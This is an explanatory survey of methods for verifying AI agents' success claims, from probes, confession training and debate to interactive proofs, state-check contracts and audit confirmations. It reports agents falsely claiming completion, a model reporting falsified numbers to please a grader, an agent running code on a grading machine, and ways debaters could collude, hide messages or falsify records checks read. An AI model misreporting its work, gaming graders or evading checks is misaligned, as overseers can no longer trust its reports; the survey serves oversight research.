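Suppose a payment tool replies "accepted" and the bank rejects the payment overnight. The agent's input is the same as it would have been if the bank had paid. Its activations depend only on its weights, its input and perhaps some randomness, so the bank's decision doesn't affect them. Neither probing those activations nor asking the agent can therefore reveal whether the bank paid.

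Many false claims of success may be honest mistakes. In most of the Kimi K3 agent's failed runs, for example, its own checks had appeared to pass. A probe for lies, however accurate, would probably miss these failures. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their probes' target as statements the model believes to be false, which excludes honest mistakes.

In *Claim Laundering*, the evidence of failure was in the models' input and affected their activations, but had little influence on their decisions. This falls somewhere between concealment and ignorance. A probe can help in such cases even though the model is not hiding anything.

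Researchers can also train a probe to predict failure without asking what the agent believes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did this for three small coding models, using automatic tests to determine which tasks had succeeded. Probes on the activations at each action had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, though they may have detected signs that a task was difficult as well as any knowledge that it had gone wrong. Predicting failure may not require activations. In *CURA* (2026), the amount of text an agent pipeline produced predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80, better than the agent's own report, because the pipeline wrote more on the tasks that it then misreported. Both methods estimate risk from past outcomes, so they need the records that decide the outcome for at least a sample of similar tasks.

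### Training a model to admit its failures

Developers can also try asking the model for the truth. Fayyazi and colleagues gave agents an instruction, called an evidence contract, before they wrote their reports. It lowered the rate of false reports by 49 percentage points for one model, Muse, but raised it by 25 points for another, gpt-oss. The researchers had predicted which models would benefit most by using a probe to measure how clearly each model's activations represented the deciding fact. Muse scored 0.94 and gpt-oss 0.03. These results fit the idea that asking helps only when the model has the information, but the researchers tested only four models. In a separate test on longer runs, the instruction barely changed how often Muse misreported violations.

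*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit errors. The researchers generated 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and made two short conversations from each question, one for each answer. After the assistant gave the answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden goals that researchers had given them. The training needed only textbook facts, but the model could already judge those for itself.

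OpenAI researchers had models write a separate confession after the main answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the task went. *Split Personality Training* reports that these confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. In the earlier refund example, the agent received a higher reward for a false claim than for an honest admission. If its confession were rewarded separately, the agent could admit the failure there and still keep the reward for the false claim, so it would have less reason to hide the failure.

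Someone still has to score the confession. The reward favours the truth if the scorer can read the payment database, but a scorer who sees only the transcript will give the highest score to whatever confession seems true, so training may again produce a human simulator. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work. This keeps the honesty training from changing how the model does that work, but the scorer still needs a way to check which confessions are true.

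Rewarding admissions whether or not they are true could also produce false ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models to imitate models with implanted quirks, then asked them about their goals. Their confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student trained to imitate a harmless model also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched none of the implanted quirks. An evaluator without the records could have taken it seriously.

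*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its oversight is, from poor to excellent, and then asking it, once it is in use, to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. A company could use its own database to provide the excellent oversight, but it would still rely on the model to extend the pattern correctly to cases nobody had checked.

A model like the late version of o3 might stop confessing once it believed that nobody could check. Højmark and colleagues repeated their honesty test with a task that the model could complete only by reporting falsified numbers, and it was again more likely to report them when it believed that the grader rewarded completed tasks.

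A company can test whether its agent admits the failures it sees without needing the bank's records. It could connect the agent to a dummy payment service, make some payments fail with an error that only the agent sees, and count how often the agent reports the failure. The company would still have to assume that the agent behaves the same way with real payments, and the test would not cover payments that the bank rejects after the agent has finished.

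## Can two models with access to the evidence inform a judge who has none?

An agent that reports on its own work has a stake in what the report says, and training it to confess is only as reliable as the scoring of its confessions. Another approach is to give a second model the same evidence and reward it for exposing the first one's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, a less capable or less informed judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that telling the truth would be the best way to win.

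Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone and answers the judge's questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where an unreliable expert seeks approval from a rater who can't tell true from false. An ordinary assistant may be right much more than half the time, so debate could beat consultancy without beating an ordinary assistant.

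### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge saw the question, one right and one wrong answer, and whatever the debaters wrote. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as word for word from the story. A round of debate could therefore reveal less than 2% of a typical story. The judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates they started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

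*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Experiment | Judges | Debaters and consultants | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
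| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |

Without any help, model judges in the second experiment were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate closed more than half of the gap between these unaided judges and a model judge that could read the story, which was right 92.5% of the time.

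The GPT-4 debates in the first experiment were no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at deceiving a judge on its own or at arguing against an opponent. Khan and colleagues had their models generate 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Judges made more mistakes as this selection made consultants more persuasive, but fewer as it made debaters more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because, in the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, training for approval made raters accept more wrong answers. However, selecting among arguments is a much weaker form of pressure than training.

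Human judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancies and debates. Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict by a human judge. In 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of those from debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A more skilful model would probably make the key evidence harder to get in a consultancy, but would probably choose better quotations in a debate. However, in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the right answer was hard to show with quotations.

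Judges in debates also had a fair idea of when they were likely to be right. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and answered 94% of those correctly. A company could send the less confident verdicts to someone who can check the records.

### Quotations that a program checks

The judges in these experiments couldn't see the full story, but Khan and colleagues used a program to check each quotation against it. The program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

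Model judges were less accurate when the quotation-checking tool was removed and they saw only the debaters' arguments. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The free-form arguments therefore helped whichever debater was defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked evidence, that debater could invent another version of the story, and a judge who can't read the original couldn't detect it. They limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence.

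Exact matching doesn't stop a debater from quoting selectively. In a story where a character lies about having been to Mars, the quote "I have been to Mars" would pass the check. The other debater can quote the passage that reveals the lie, which is one reason to have two debaters.

A company could easily build a tool that certifies quotations from an agent's log. If the payment service replied "accepted", the tool could certify that the log contains this reply. That would help a judge who can't read the whole log, but it wouldn't show whether the bank paid. To certify a quotation from the bank's ledger, the tool would have to read the ledger, and then it could report the entry without a debate between the models. Alternatively, the bank could sign the extract.

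### A hidden bank balance

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed statements that a sender can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. In their model, an informed sender can convey something if the sender and receiver want similar things. As their interests diverge, the sender can credibly convey only vaguer information, and eventually none. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts instead studied people who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. A receiver who knows what they could have shown can treat silence as a sign that the facts are unfavourable, so anyone with favourable facts has a reason to show them.

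Suppose a claimant qualifies for a benefit if their bank balance on 1 June was below $5,000. Model A argues that the claimant qualifies and Model B argues the opposite. Both models have read the bank statement and argue only to win. The judge hasn't read it and starts out 60% confident that the claimant qualifies.

First, suppose nobody can check what the models write. A gives the balance as $3,200 and B gives it as $7,400. A would write a figure below $5,000 whatever the statement showed, and B would write one above it. The exchange is therefore equally likely whether or not the claimant qualifies:

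new odds = old odds × (chance of this exchange if the claimant qualifies ÷ chance if not) = 1.5 × 1

The judge's belief stays at 60%. More rounds and more detail don't help, because a debater that can invent a balance can also invent a payee and a date.

Now each model can show one line of the statement, which a program checks against the bank's copy. If the balance was $3,200, A shows the line for 1 June and the judge's belief rises to 100%. If it was $7,400, B shows that line and the belief falls to 0%.

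The second model matters because a genuine line can mislead. Suppose A argues alone and shows that the balance on 20 May was $3,200. If 90% of people who qualify and 45% of those who don't had less than $5,000 on that day, a judge who doesn't ask why A chose that line becomes 75% confident that the person qualifies. A more suspicious judge wonders why A didn't show the line for 1 June and concludes that it is unfavourable. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can make up for a receiver's lack of suspicion. Here, B would show the line for 1 June, and even the trusting judge would get the right answer.

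The suspicious judge can also go wrong if A never had the line. Suppose the page for 1 June is missing from 30% of statements, whether or not the claimant qualifies. If A is alone and shows nothing, the judge should reason that A would show nothing 30% of the time when the claimant qualifies and always when they don't. The judge's belief that the claimant qualifies falls to (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1), or about 31%, and a claimant who qualifies but has a missing page will probably lose. If B is there too and also shows nothing, the page must be missing, since one of them would have gained by showing it. The judge's belief then returns to 60%, which is correct for someone with no evidence.

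### Error bounds when each side has private evidence

A dispute may depend on many pieces of evidence, with some on each side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. The politician has time to check only four cases from each. Both economists can easily find four, so their doing so doesn't help the politician work out who has the 32.

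The politician can do better by ranking all possible sets of four cases at random, announcing the ranking, and choosing the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets, and the one with eight can form only 70. The probability that the wrong economist has the highest-ranked set available to either of them is therefore 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If each submitted a single case, the probability would be 8/40, or 20%.

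This rule works even if neither economist knows what the other could submit. Heckett and Conitzer prove that in debates with such private information, a rule can make the error fall roughly in inverse proportion to how many more arguments the right side has, and that no rule can guarantee a faster fall in general. The error can fall much faster when each side knows what the other could submit.

The politician can't see the full collection of cases but can check any case an economist submits. If the politician couldn't check them, each economist could invent as many cases as the other. If each side were equally likely to be right, any rule for choosing between them would pick the wrong one half the time. Refund disputes are also harder than this example because a single bank entry may decide the dispute, and there may be no other evidence to count.

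### Judges who lack skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without hidden evidence. When only the debaters could read an article, language-model judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but no more accurate than when they could read the article themselves. On mathematics, coding, logic and other questions where judges and debaters saw the same material, weaker judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

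Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the consultant, the judges rejected its wrong choices much more often and accepted its right ones slightly less often.

Later experiments have found larger gains for judges who lack skill. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the two models argued. Debate raised the judges' macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings. It made no difference in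 the other two.

Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests why the result may not carry over to judges who cannot see the evidence. If a critic says that a particular input makes a program fail, the judge can work through the code to check. But if the critic writes "the bank rejected this payment", a judge without the bank's record cannot check the claim.

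Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique provided almost all the benefit and that later rebuttals added no measurable improvement. A company whose evaluators can see the evidence but struggle to interpret it could therefore try a single critique before running a full debate.

Debate can help human judges where it doesn't help weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The judges lacked expertise, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above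 chance.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. In one test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the second change could be due to chance. The human and AI judges started from very different levels of accuracy, so the study doesn't show that people are better judges overall.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate also helped human judges assess claims about COVID-19. The judges lacked expertise and often held strong views, while the debaters could cite scientific sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. When consultants argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% of those judges kept the right answer.

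*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent experiment to the bank balance, because its judges again could not read the story being debated. The researchers evolved instructions for debaters over 20 generations, keeping those that won debates in one version and those that helped the judge find the right answer in another. On new questions, debaters selected for winning led judges to the right answer at least as often as those selected for truth. That may not last as debaters get better at deception. In one run, instructions in a category called "Deception" had the highest average rating by the end.

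### What interactive proofs ask the verifier to check

Theorists have tried to replace the judge's impression with a guarantee by using interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a more powerful, untrusted prover and has only a small chance of accepting a false claim. To apply this to AI, researchers treat outside facts as an oracle, a black box that answers queries and could stand for a person's judgement or a database. The verifier can make only a few oracle queries, because a full check would take too many.

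*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one such scheme, which adapts debate. The first model goes through a long computation and reports a probability for the result of each step. If the second model objects to a step, the verifier queries the oracle repeatedly about that step and compares the average with the first model's report. The verifier doesn't have to check the rest of the computation. But if the disputed step is whether the bank paid, the verifier has to query the bank's record. If the second model doesn't object, the verifier accepts the first model's answer without any queries.

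Holland and colleagues also show that a debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. A debater can slant each report too slightly for an objection to succeed, and the slants can add up to a message about something other than the question being debated. A model might win a refund dispute honestly and still choose its quotations to suggest that the customer is a cheat.

Schemes with a single prover don't need an honest opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents some for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. To get a false result past the verifier, the prover must misreport more than that share, and random spot checks are likely to catch it. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. One of the schemes needs only a single query, but it works only for an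 oracle with a special algebraic structure.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes such checks more efficient by restoring the model being questioned to an earlier state. After the model has fixed its answers, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about one answer, restores the saved state and asks about another. The model can't adjust its second reply to fit the first question, because it retains no trace of that question. This works only if the verifier controls the machine and the model has no outside storage. An agent that can write to a database or send itself an email could leave notes that survive the rewinding.

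Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on claims about how an image classifier had voted on many partial views of a handwritten digit. The largest test had about 67 million votes, of which the verifier checked about 80. To change the result, a dishonest prover would have had to misreport roughly 31% of the votes. Each random check would have at least a 31% chance of exposing the prover, so the chance of passing 77 such checks is at most 0.69 to the power of 77, which is less than one in two trillion.

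The same reasoning applies if an agent claims that most of 10,000 refunds reached their customers when only 3,000 did. To support that claim, it must misreport just over 2,000 entries, or 20%, so an evaluator who opens 20 entries at random has only about a 1% chance of finding nothing wrong. But the evaluator still has to open those 20 entries, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple majority like this, a verifier could get the answer without a prover by sampling about as many entries itself. The proof is more useful when the agent has done complicated work with the entries. For a single refund, one entry decides the answer, so the evaluator must read that entry.

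Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single false detail. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person questions a model about its claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model answers, and asking the model to explain itself doesn't count. If one of 200 requirements is violated, an organiser who checks 20 randomly chosen requirements against the room and speaker records has only a 10% chance of finding the violation.

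These schemes can reduce a million lookups to a few dozen, but an evaluator who can't make any lookups can't carry them out. Another person or a program could do the lookups, but the evaluator would then have to trust that person or program.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Debate also depends on the second model objecting when the first one is wrong. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi, this requires that both models have equal ability and the right incentives, and that one of them be truthful. The debaters in the experiments above were often copies of the same model, but the researchers set them against each other, so the results provide no evidence about models that cooperate to mislead a judge.

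In the bank example, silence from both models brought the judge back to 60% because either model would have revealed a line that helped its side. If both were trying to get the claim approved, B could hide a balance of $7,400 and the judge would wrongly conclude that the page was missing. Rewarding B for winning should discourage this, but the reward depends on the judge's verdict. When nobody can check the evidence, a truthful B wins no more often than a dishonest one, so training does not favour the truth.

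Interactive proofs can tolerate some collusion. Guan and colleagues explain that some older schemes use several provers that may agree on a strategy in advance but can't communicate during questioning, much as police question suspects separately. Rewinding gives similar protection with only one model. The verifier still needs to check some of the oracle's answers for itself, because separate provers can tell the same lie about a bank entry.

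Two models can also fail together when neither is deceptive, because they may make the same errors. Suppose an agent sends 70 false refund messages and a critic catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If the critic shares none of them, 14 false messages pass. If it would have misread the log the same way in half the cases, those 35 messages pass along with seven of the others, for a total of 42. Using a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but the critic also has to be good at the task. In the two pairings where debate didn't help Elasky and colleagues' judges, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

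Adding judges may not fix this either. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

Even using two very different models would leave some mistakes uncorrected, such as counting a payment as made when the bank rejects it after the log ends. The second model could warn that a payment accepted by the payment service may still fail, which might persuade the judge to wait or ask the bank, but it couldn't identify which accepted payments had failed.

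## What changes when an independent program reads the records?

A company may not want reviewers browsing its payment database, which holds other customers' details. But it may be willing to install a program that checks a single fact, such as whether a given order has a refund of $686. This state check reads the deciding record independently of the agent. It needs only read access, and the evaluator doesn't have to see anything except the result.

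### How a completion contract works

Orzechowski and colleagues call their version of this a completion contract. It has four steps:

1. Before the agent gets the task, an operator fills in a template with a condition that a program can test, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible for meeting it and a plan for recovery. The agent has no part in writing the condition. For a refund, the condition could be that the payment ledger contains exactly one refund of $686 for this order.
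2. While the agent works, a separate program reads the relevant state at fixed intervals until the deadline. The agent never sees these readings, and nothing the agent writes counts as evidence.
3. The program reaches a verdict. The contract is fulfilled if a reading taken by the deadline met the condition, and violated if the readings worked but none of them met it. If the program couldn't read enough to decide, the verdict is "not determined".
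4. The system releases the agent's report of completion only if the contract is fulfilled. Otherwise it follows the recovery plan, which might mean running the agent again if it never issued a valid command, or waiting if it did and the service is slow.

The third verdict keeps a database outage from counting as either a success or a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a similar check after each tool call that returns true, false or unknown. The deadline also stays fixed, so if a file arrives late, the original attempt remains a violation and any recovery is recorded separately.

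### Five ways of accepting the same work

Orzechowski and colleagues tried this on the live storage service described earlier. Agents built on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3, each made eight attempts to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds. The program checked every three seconds whether the file's size at that site matched the original. The sizes matched in time in 33 of the 56 attempts.

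The researchers then worked out what each of their five ways of accepting a task would have decided about these runs. They did the same for 56 placements in which they had added a delay that made the deadline impossible to meet, and for 56 deletions, 16 of which failed.

| Way of deciding | False passes among 23 failed placements | False alarms among 33 successful placements | False passes among 56 delayed placements | False passes among 16 failed deletions |
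|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Alarms from calls and service health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has zeros because the researchers used the readings until the deadline to define which runs had succeeded. That method's results therefore could not differ from the right answer. The table shows how far the other four methods' results differ from it.

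Monitoring the agents' calls and the service's health worked poorly because a call can succeed without having any effect. Some agents gave a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and showed no fault, but no file moved.

The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made almost no false passes, but it also rejected most of the good work. It accepted none of the 56 deletion runs, although 40 had succeeded. It returned "not determined" for 44 and called the other 12 failures, correctly in seven cases. A judge that can't see whether any copies remain has good reason to abstain, but a company that relied on this one to approve deletions would never approve any.

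A single reading was nearly perfect for placements but passed more than half of the failed deletions. A deletion succeeded only if, by its deadline, the file's path was gone and no site still held any of its data. An accurate reading taken after the deadline can therefore lead to the wrong verdict. If the last copy disappears after 35 seconds and the agent reports after 40, the reading shows no remaining data, even though the deletion missed its deadline. This may explain some of the nine false passes.

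The result also depends on the deadline. In 19 of the 56 ordinary placements, the file never arrived because the agent had not started a transfer or had aimed it at the wrong place. Of the other 37 files, none had arrived after 10 seconds, 15 had after 20 seconds and 33 had after 30. With a 10-second deadline, every run would have been a violation, and the result would have reflected the speed of the storage service more than the agents' behavior.

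### Enforcing the contract

In new runs, the researchers let the verdict control whether the agent's report went out. Of 112 placements, half of them with the added delay, 109 ended in an accepted completion and three ended openly as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, though the true contradiction rate could be as high as 3.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. All 50 deletions also ended in an accepted completion, and later readings contradicted none of them, with an upper limit of 7.1% for the contradiction rate.

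These later readings, like the earlier ones, checked the files' size but not their contents. They show that the files were still in place, but not that they were intact.

Much of the benefit came from recovery. In 29 of the 56 ordinary placements, the first attempt failed and the system then got the file to its destination by running the agent again or checking again later. Waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56, because it doesn't help when the agent never started the transfer. With the added delay, every first attempt missed the deadline, and 53 of the 56 files arrived after recovery.

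Enforcement raised the researchers' model usage costs by 5 to 17%. This range covers only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with eight runs in each condition, and excludes the cost of the storage service. The checking program itself used little computing power. In a separate test, it monitored 100 open contracts using about a third of one processor core.

For refunds, the larger drawback might be delay. A bank can take days to settle a payment, and the system would have to hold back the message that the refund has gone through until then. The agent could still tell the customer that it had requested the refund.

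### When a repair does not last

Reading until a deadline can still produce a false pass if one good reading is enough. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faults in running business software. In a variant of one task, an outside process put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each of these reports followed a test write to the database that succeeded because it happened to fall in the gap before the fault returned.

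The benchmark's own checks failed all 11. These checks measure how the system performs for three minutes after the agent stops, while simulated users keep sending requests. On the unmodified task, the same agent repaired the fault and correctly reported doing so in all 17 runs, so the false reports seem to have come from the agent trusting a single test that passed by chance.

The completion contract for file placement might miss an intermittent fault, because it requires only one reading that meets the condition. Suppose a fault is absent 20% of the time and the program takes ten readings at unrelated moments. The chance that at least one reading looks healthy is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, while the chance that all ten do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Accepting the first good reading is reasonable for a file transfer, since a file that has arrived usually stays. A repair, or a refund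 that the bank might reverse, should count as complete only if the result holds for a set period.

Even without a saboteur, repairs in the benchmark often do not last. In 782 of its 3,000 ordinary runs, the change was in place when the agent declared the work finished but did not survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault.

### Agents that look and still get it wrong

Another option is to give the agent itself access to the record and tell it to check before reporting. The agents in the storage experiment already had that access. Of the 21 false reports of completion in ordinary placements, 20 came after the agent had read something back from the service:

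- In six runs it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway.
- In five it saw that the service had accepted the transfer job and took this to mean that the file had arrived.
- In four it read the total size of the folder and mistook it for the size of the file.
- In five the file did arrive, but after the deadline. (Another count in the paper gives four late arrivals.)

Orzechowski and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they gave some agents the exact condition and deadline and told them to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. These instructions reduced failures from 23 in 56 runs to eight, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

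*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that controlled robot arms in simulated tasks, such as setting a table or dropping blocks through matching holes. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, claimed success in 70.9% of the episodes it failed.

The researchers then gave the last camera images the agent had received to a judge that had taken no part in the task. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model as the agent, which suggests that the model could interpret the images but did not use them properly when deciding whether it had finished. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again. The detection rates would mean less if the judge also rejected many real successes,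 a problem that Mohammadi's paired comparison revealed in transcript judges.

Checking each step helped little. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and these agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. When the agent received the results, the share of failed episodes that it ended by claiming success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. That was a drop from 14 false claims to 13, with 60 episodes in each condition. When the system also retried failed steps automatically, the share fell to 75%, but the number of false claims rose to 15 because more episodes failed. A robot can place every fork and knife successfully and still set the table wrongly, so the check has to cover the result the user asked for.

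### Letting a second model inspect the system

Someone has to write a condition for each kind of task, so a company with thousands of kinds may prefer to have a second language model inspect the system and judge the work. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested this on 516 records of agents' work, covering web research, files, databases and office software. For all but the web research, they recreated the state the agent had left behind and let the judging model inspect it with tools.

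Access to the records raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without access, so a stronger judge could make up for some of the missing evidence on these tasks. Even a stronger judge could not do so where successes and failures had identical transcripts.

The judges with access still passed between 35% and 57% of the failed runs on files and databases. On file tasks, access mainly helped DeepSeek confirm good work. DeepSeek rejected about 30% of good runs without access and 9% with it, but passed about half of the failed runs either way.

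Most of the remaining errors came from poor use of the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread what its tools returned in 56% of its errors and reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in another 37%. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found the remaining copies and worked out that the instruction probably covered them too, but it still passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation of the instruction "defensible".

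A fixed condition avoids this because its author has to choose an interpretation before the agent starts. But the fixed programs for these tasks can't be compared fairly with the judges. Shi and colleagues used those programs to label the runs, with people correcting mistakes, so the programs would score well against labels they helped produce.

### What the condition leaves out

A fixed program can make the same mistake every time it runs. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes a design for checking agents' work, points out that such a program misses any error its condition does not cover. If the condition is only that a refund of $686 exists, an agent passes even if it issues two refunds, or refunds the right customer but also cancels another customer's order.

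Side effects like these are hard to list in advance. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to archive certain files before deleting them and leave everything else alone. The original check passed runs in which the agent also created an archive nobody had asked for. The revised check compared the whole file system with the expected result and allowed only the necessary actions.

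That comparison works in a simulation where nothing else is happening. In a live payment database, hundreds of legitimate changes might happen in the same minute, and the checking program would have to work out which ones the agent made. It would also need access to far more than one order, which the company wanted to avoid. As a compromise, the program could check the customer's account and the list of commands the agent issued.

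Conditions can also be too strict. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, estimates that its fixed checks wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before the researchers corrected the checks. The researchers found these mistakes by examining cases where the checks disagreed with a language model, which compared the agent's database changes with a reference solution and allowed valid alternatives.

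### A correct record and a false statement

A state check tests what the agent did, so it may miss the agent's lies about its actions. In another of Huang and colleagues' training tasks, an agent had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two runs it tried a route without permission, and the system rejected the delivery. The agent apologised for the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. Both runs later ended with a proper delivery and received full reward, because the check tested only the final state.

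Rewarding the real outcome removes the incentive to claim a refund that never happens, which was the main problem when raters saw only the message. But it gives the agent no reason to be truthful in the meantime. If the agent tells a customer on Monday that a refund has gone through, then notices that it failed and issues it on Thursday, the customer may already have spent the money.

*MultiVerse* addresses this by separately checking the database, the agent's final message and whether the agent followed instructions. An attempt must pass every check that applies. The final-message check would not catch the false claim about the audio clips, because the agent made it earlier in the conversation. Catching it would require comparing each statement with the state of the system when the agent made it, which requires keeping the readings as well as the final verdict.

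### When the agent can change what the program reads

Orzechowski and colleagues designed their contracts for agents that make mistakes, and they exclude agents that try to evade the check. Giving the checking program read-only access doesn't stop the agent from altering the record. An agent with permission to edit the "refunded" field in an order database can make the check pass without sending any money.

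In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker starts when an agent says it has finished a task on a computer. The checker can see the original task and the machine, but not the agent's messages or reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it with its own account. It has to find the file or database named in the task, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent created. These checks would not help if the agent had falsified the named file.

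Limiting the agent's tools removes some of the opportunities. In the storage experiment, the system blocked 117 calls to operations the task did not require. The grading program also needs protection. In an earlier version of *Incident-Arena*, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine.

The safest record to read is one that the agent cannot write to. For a refund, that would usually be the payment provider's ledger instead of the company's order database, and the provider would have to agree to let the program read it.

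## How can a record holder vouch for a fact without opening its records?

A payment provider may refuse to let another company's program read its ledger, and a bank almost certainly would, but either could answer a question about a single entry. Financial auditors have relied on such answers for decades, because a company's own books can't prove that it has the money it reports.

### How auditors confirm a bank balance

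To check a client's bank balance, an auditor writes to the bank, with the client's permission, and asks how much the client held on a given date. The bank looks up the account and replies to the auditor, who sees nothing else in the bank's records. Auditors call this external confirmation.

The international auditing standard ISA 505 requires auditors to control the confirmation process. They decide what to ask and whom to ask, send the request, and have the reply sent directly to them, so that neither the request nor the reply passes through the client. If a reply looks doubtful, they must look for other evidence. A companion standard leaves auditors to judge when a confirmation is worth requesting.

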